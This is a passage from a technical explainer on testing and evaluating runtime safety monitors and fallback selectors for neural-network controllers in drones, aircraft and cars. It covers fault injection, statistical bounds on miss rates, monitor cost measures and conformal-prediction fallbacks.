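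For a 16-layer network that the full check had found to be faulty, increasing the monitor's look-ahead time from four to 20 seconds raised the number of runs with a warning from 5 to 181 out of 323. A warning means that the function is wrong somewhere the satellite could go, but the satellite would not necessarily have crashed. Short look-aheads therefore miss faults, but lengthening them can interrupt flights that would have been safe.

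### Tests that selectors need

Proofs leave out much of what can go wrong in the finished software. An ordinary test checks whether an input gives the right output, but a selector's behaviour also depends on timing and on what it did before. Its tests should therefore include at least these cases:

| Case | Example for the landing drone | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Value exactly at the threshold | The altimeter reads 20.0 m | The selector makes one defined choice |
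| Repeated crossings | Readings alternate between 19.9 and 20.1 m | The number of switches stays within the design limit |
| Late signal | The reading is half a second old | The selector allows for its age or rejects it |
| Missing signal | The altimeter stops, or repeats its last value | The selector treats this as a fault, not as level flight |
| Unavailable fallback | The low-altitude detector doesn't start | The drone stops descending |
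| Switch during a switch | A gust lifts the drone while the low-altitude detector is starting | One working detector stays in use throughout |

A rule that specifies one detector "above 20 metres" and another "below 20 metres" does not cover 20 metres itself. In the gust case, a program might stop the medium-altitude detector as soon as it starts the other, then cancel the change when the drone rises, leaving neither running. Testers should time faults to coincide with the selector's timers, since the spikes on Qantas flight 72 did harm only when they were 1.2 seconds apart.

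The order in which processes run can matter too. SOTER's testing tool systematically tests the possible orders, using simple stand-ins for components from other suppliers.

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the selector responds. Desai and colleagues put bugs into the drone's route planner so that it sometimes planned a path through an obstacle. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes tests in which engineers deliberately used badly trained networks to steer a taxiing aircraft by camera. One network had been trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. The monitors slowed or stopped the aircraft before it broke a safety requirement. Cofer shows individual runs and gives no success rate.

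That system also selects among its monitors, which estimate the aircraft's position from GPS, camera images or inertial sensors. Engineers generated the selector from a formal specification, with a proof that it is correct. But the monitors are not fully independent, because the camera estimate resets the GPS estimate and the inertial estimate starts from the better of the two. A wrong camera reading at the moment of a reset would therefore be a good fault to inject in a test.

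He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, study a similar taxiing aircraft that can switch between two neural networks and a conventional fallback. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so one simulator can do at most 480 a day. Their software uses earlier results to choose new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds failures efficiently, but the share of failures in these tests doesn't show how often the system would fail in normal use. He and Schumann also require that a switch neither jolts the aircraft nor starts a series of further switches, so their design can phase one model out gradually. *RTAEval* (2023) provides a framework that lets developers compare their own switching rules by running them in a simulator and recording the results.

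### The same lane change with and without a check

A direct way to test a safety check is to run the same scenario with and without it. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) does this for *arbitration graphs*, which choose among driving behaviours such as following a lane, changing lanes or parking. Each behaviour has a condition that determines when it is applicable. The original arbitrator ranks the applicable behaviours by preference and carries out the top one. The new version checks their commands in that order and uses the first that passes.

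A behaviour passes only if it supplies a planned path and an emergency path that avoids every place other vehicles could reach under worst-case assumptions. If no normal behaviour passes, the car can continue its last manoeuvre, follow the last emergency path or, as a last resort, stop.

The researchers made the condition for changing lanes too optimistic and simulated a fast car approaching from behind in the next lane. Without the check, the vehicle chose to change lanes after 1.9 seconds and collided at 5.3 seconds. With the check, it rejected the lane change and slowed down until the other car had passed.

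The scenario, which was designed to cause a collision, shows that the check can catch this particular mistake. Spieker and colleagues describe this as a reduction in accident risk, but a single scenario can't show how much the risk falls. The emergency stop doesn't have to pass the check, because the car must always have an action available. Testers therefore need to examine the stop separately, including in places where stopping is dangerous, such as a motorway.

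### How many failures a test needs

To estimate a selector's miss rate, engineers need cases in which the primary fails. Suppose it fails *n* times and the selector catches every failure. If the true miss rate is *m* and the failures are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for *m* gives the 95% upper bound, which for large *n* is approximately

*m* = 3/*n*

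The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. After 30 failures without a miss, the bound is 3/30, or about 10%. If the primary fails once in 1,000 uses, collecting 30 failures takes about 30,000 uses. A bound of 1% requires 300 failures, or about 300,000 uses. If the primary fails only once in 10,000 uses, both bounds take ten times as many uses to reach, so improving the primary makes the selector harder to test.

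A perfect record is also a demanding requirement. A selector that really misses 5% of failures has only a 21% chance of catching 30 in a row. Engineers can plan a larger test that allows some misses and still shows a miss rate below 10%:

| Misses allowed | Primary failures needed | Uses needed at one failure per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 46,000 |
| 2 | 61 | 61,000 |
| 3 | 76 | 76,000 |

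Testers have to choose the row before the test. If they start with 29 failures and extend the test after every miss, they have more than one chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Injecting faults produces failures much faster, but the bound then applies only to the kind of fault injected. A selector that catches 30 networks trained only on morning images may still miss the errors of a well-trained network, which are likely to be subtler.

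The data used to choose the threshold can't also serve as the final test. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a selector, with different signals and thresholds, on the same 30 failures, and each version has a true miss rate of 10%. Each version has a 4% chance of catching all 30 failures. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one version catches all 30 is 58%. The engineers would probably pick that version and claim a miss rate below 10%, although it is no better than the others. In most cases, they would discover the mistake by testing it on a new set of failures.

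### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

The miss rate leaves out how much harm each error does and what the monitor's false alarms cost. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures. They score what happens after each output in two ways, for safety and for progress with the task, and compare the averages:

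| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Safety gain | Safety with the monitor, minus safety without it |
| Residual hazard | Safety with a perfect model, minus safety with the monitor |
| Availability cost | Task progress without the monitor, minus progress with it |

The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. In the simplest case, every missed error counts as 1 against safety and every false alarm as 1 against availability. The first stage of the traffic-sign cascade described earlier then has a safety gain of 0.320, a residual hazard of 0.055 and an availability cost of 0.098. The first two add up to 0.375, the share of images that the first classifier got wrong. (This treats every rejection as a missing answer, although the cascade passes the image on.)

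The safety gain is negative if needless interventions, such as emergency braking, cause more harm than the monitor prevents. Researchers can measure these effects by repeating the same simulated journeys with and without the monitor, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes.

Using several monitors usually raises both the safety gain and the availability cost. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types of monitor: those that check the operating conditions, those that check an input's similarity to the training data, and those that check for signs that the model itself is failing. They recommend combining these because each can miss what another catches. But if three monitors each independently reject 10% of good inputs, together they reject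 about 27%.

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures are valid only for one model in one set of operating conditions. Retraining the primary can make a monitor less effective, as it did in the simulated car, so a perfect record on 30 of the old primary's failures puts no bound on the monitor's miss rate for the new one. A proof like SOTER's can still hold after retraining, provided that the new primary runs as often as required and its commands stay within the assumed range. If the fallback is replaced, engineers must prove the safe-fallback and recovery conditions again and remeasure how often the fallback fails after a switch. Zheng and colleagues argue that evidence from architecture, testing and verification should stay distinguishable, because each supports a different part of the decision during operation. Keeping the evidence separate also makes it easier to see what an upgrade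 has invalidated.

### Statistical guarantees for a learned fallback

SOTER needs a fallback with a safety proof, which may not exist for a complicated system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) replaces the proof with measured error limits. In its simulation, a car has to overtake a slower one while a third comes towards it. The primary drives forward without avoiding the other cars. Each fallback is a learned controller with a learned *value function* *V*, which estimates how much safety margin the fallback can keep when it starts from a given state. A positive value means the fallback is expected to avoid a collision.

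The method first measures how far *V* overestimates the safety margin. For each model, the researchers sampled 10,000 states, one per journey, and simulated the fallback from each to measure the margin it achieved. They then chose a correction *q* that covered the overestimate in all but a share α of the cases. In operation, the system switches to the fallback when *V* − *q* for the next state is zero or less. With α = 0.06, the best model needed a correction of 0.87 and the worst 2.37. At an estimated margin of 1.5, the system would therefore leave the primary in control if it used the best model, but switch to the fallback if it used the worst.

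This technique, *conformal prediction*, guarantees that *V* − *q* is a true lower limit with a probability of at least 94%, averaged over possible calibration samples. It assumes that the states in operation come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. The corrected rule can break that assumption because it switches earlier and so takes the car into different states.

The researchers therefore test the finished system on *N* new journeys from independent random starting states. If *k* of them end in a collision or leave the road, they describe the probability of a safe journey with a Beta distribution with parameters *N* − *k* and *k* + 1. When *k* is zero, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is again about 3/*N*. This result holds however good or bad the models are, provided the new journeys start from the same range of situations as journeys in real use.

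With α = 0.06, the results over 50 journeys were:

| System | Journeys with a violation |
|---|---|
| Primary alone | 23 |
| Five fallbacks, each used alone with the primary | 4, 11, 1, 2 and 3 |
| All five, reselecting at every step | 2 |
| All five, committing to one | 3 |

The fallback with 11 violations had the largest correction, and this extra caution in the threshold made that system less safe than the others. The fallback took over too early, in situations it had rarely met in training, and Tabbara and colleagues think this caused many of its violations.

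When all five fallbacks were available, the selector used the one with the highest corrected value. The committing version kept that fallback until the primary could take over again, while the reselecting version chose again at every step. Reselecting did better, according to Tabbara and colleagues, because the car could always follow the fallback that was safest in its current state and so got out of danger sooner. With α = 0.06 the difference was one journey in 50, which could easily be chance. Reselecting also generally succeeded more often at other values of α, most clearly at the smallest. The researchers found no sign of the instability that frequent switching can cause, but they tested only one driving task.

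Correcting each model individually doesn't stop one overconfident model from preventing a switch, because the primary keeps control if *any* of the five corrected values is positive. Each limit may be wrong 6% of the time, so in the worst case at least one of the five is wrong 30% of the time. The main evidence for the group is therefore the test on new journeys. Two violations in 50 journeys give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the group's failure rate, which is far below the primary's 46% but far too high for a real car.

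The group did not beat its best member, which had only one violation. The five models differed only in their random starting values, so the selector had little specialised skill to choose from. Tabbara and colleagues suggest training specialists for different situations instead. Such a group would need new corrections and new test journeys.
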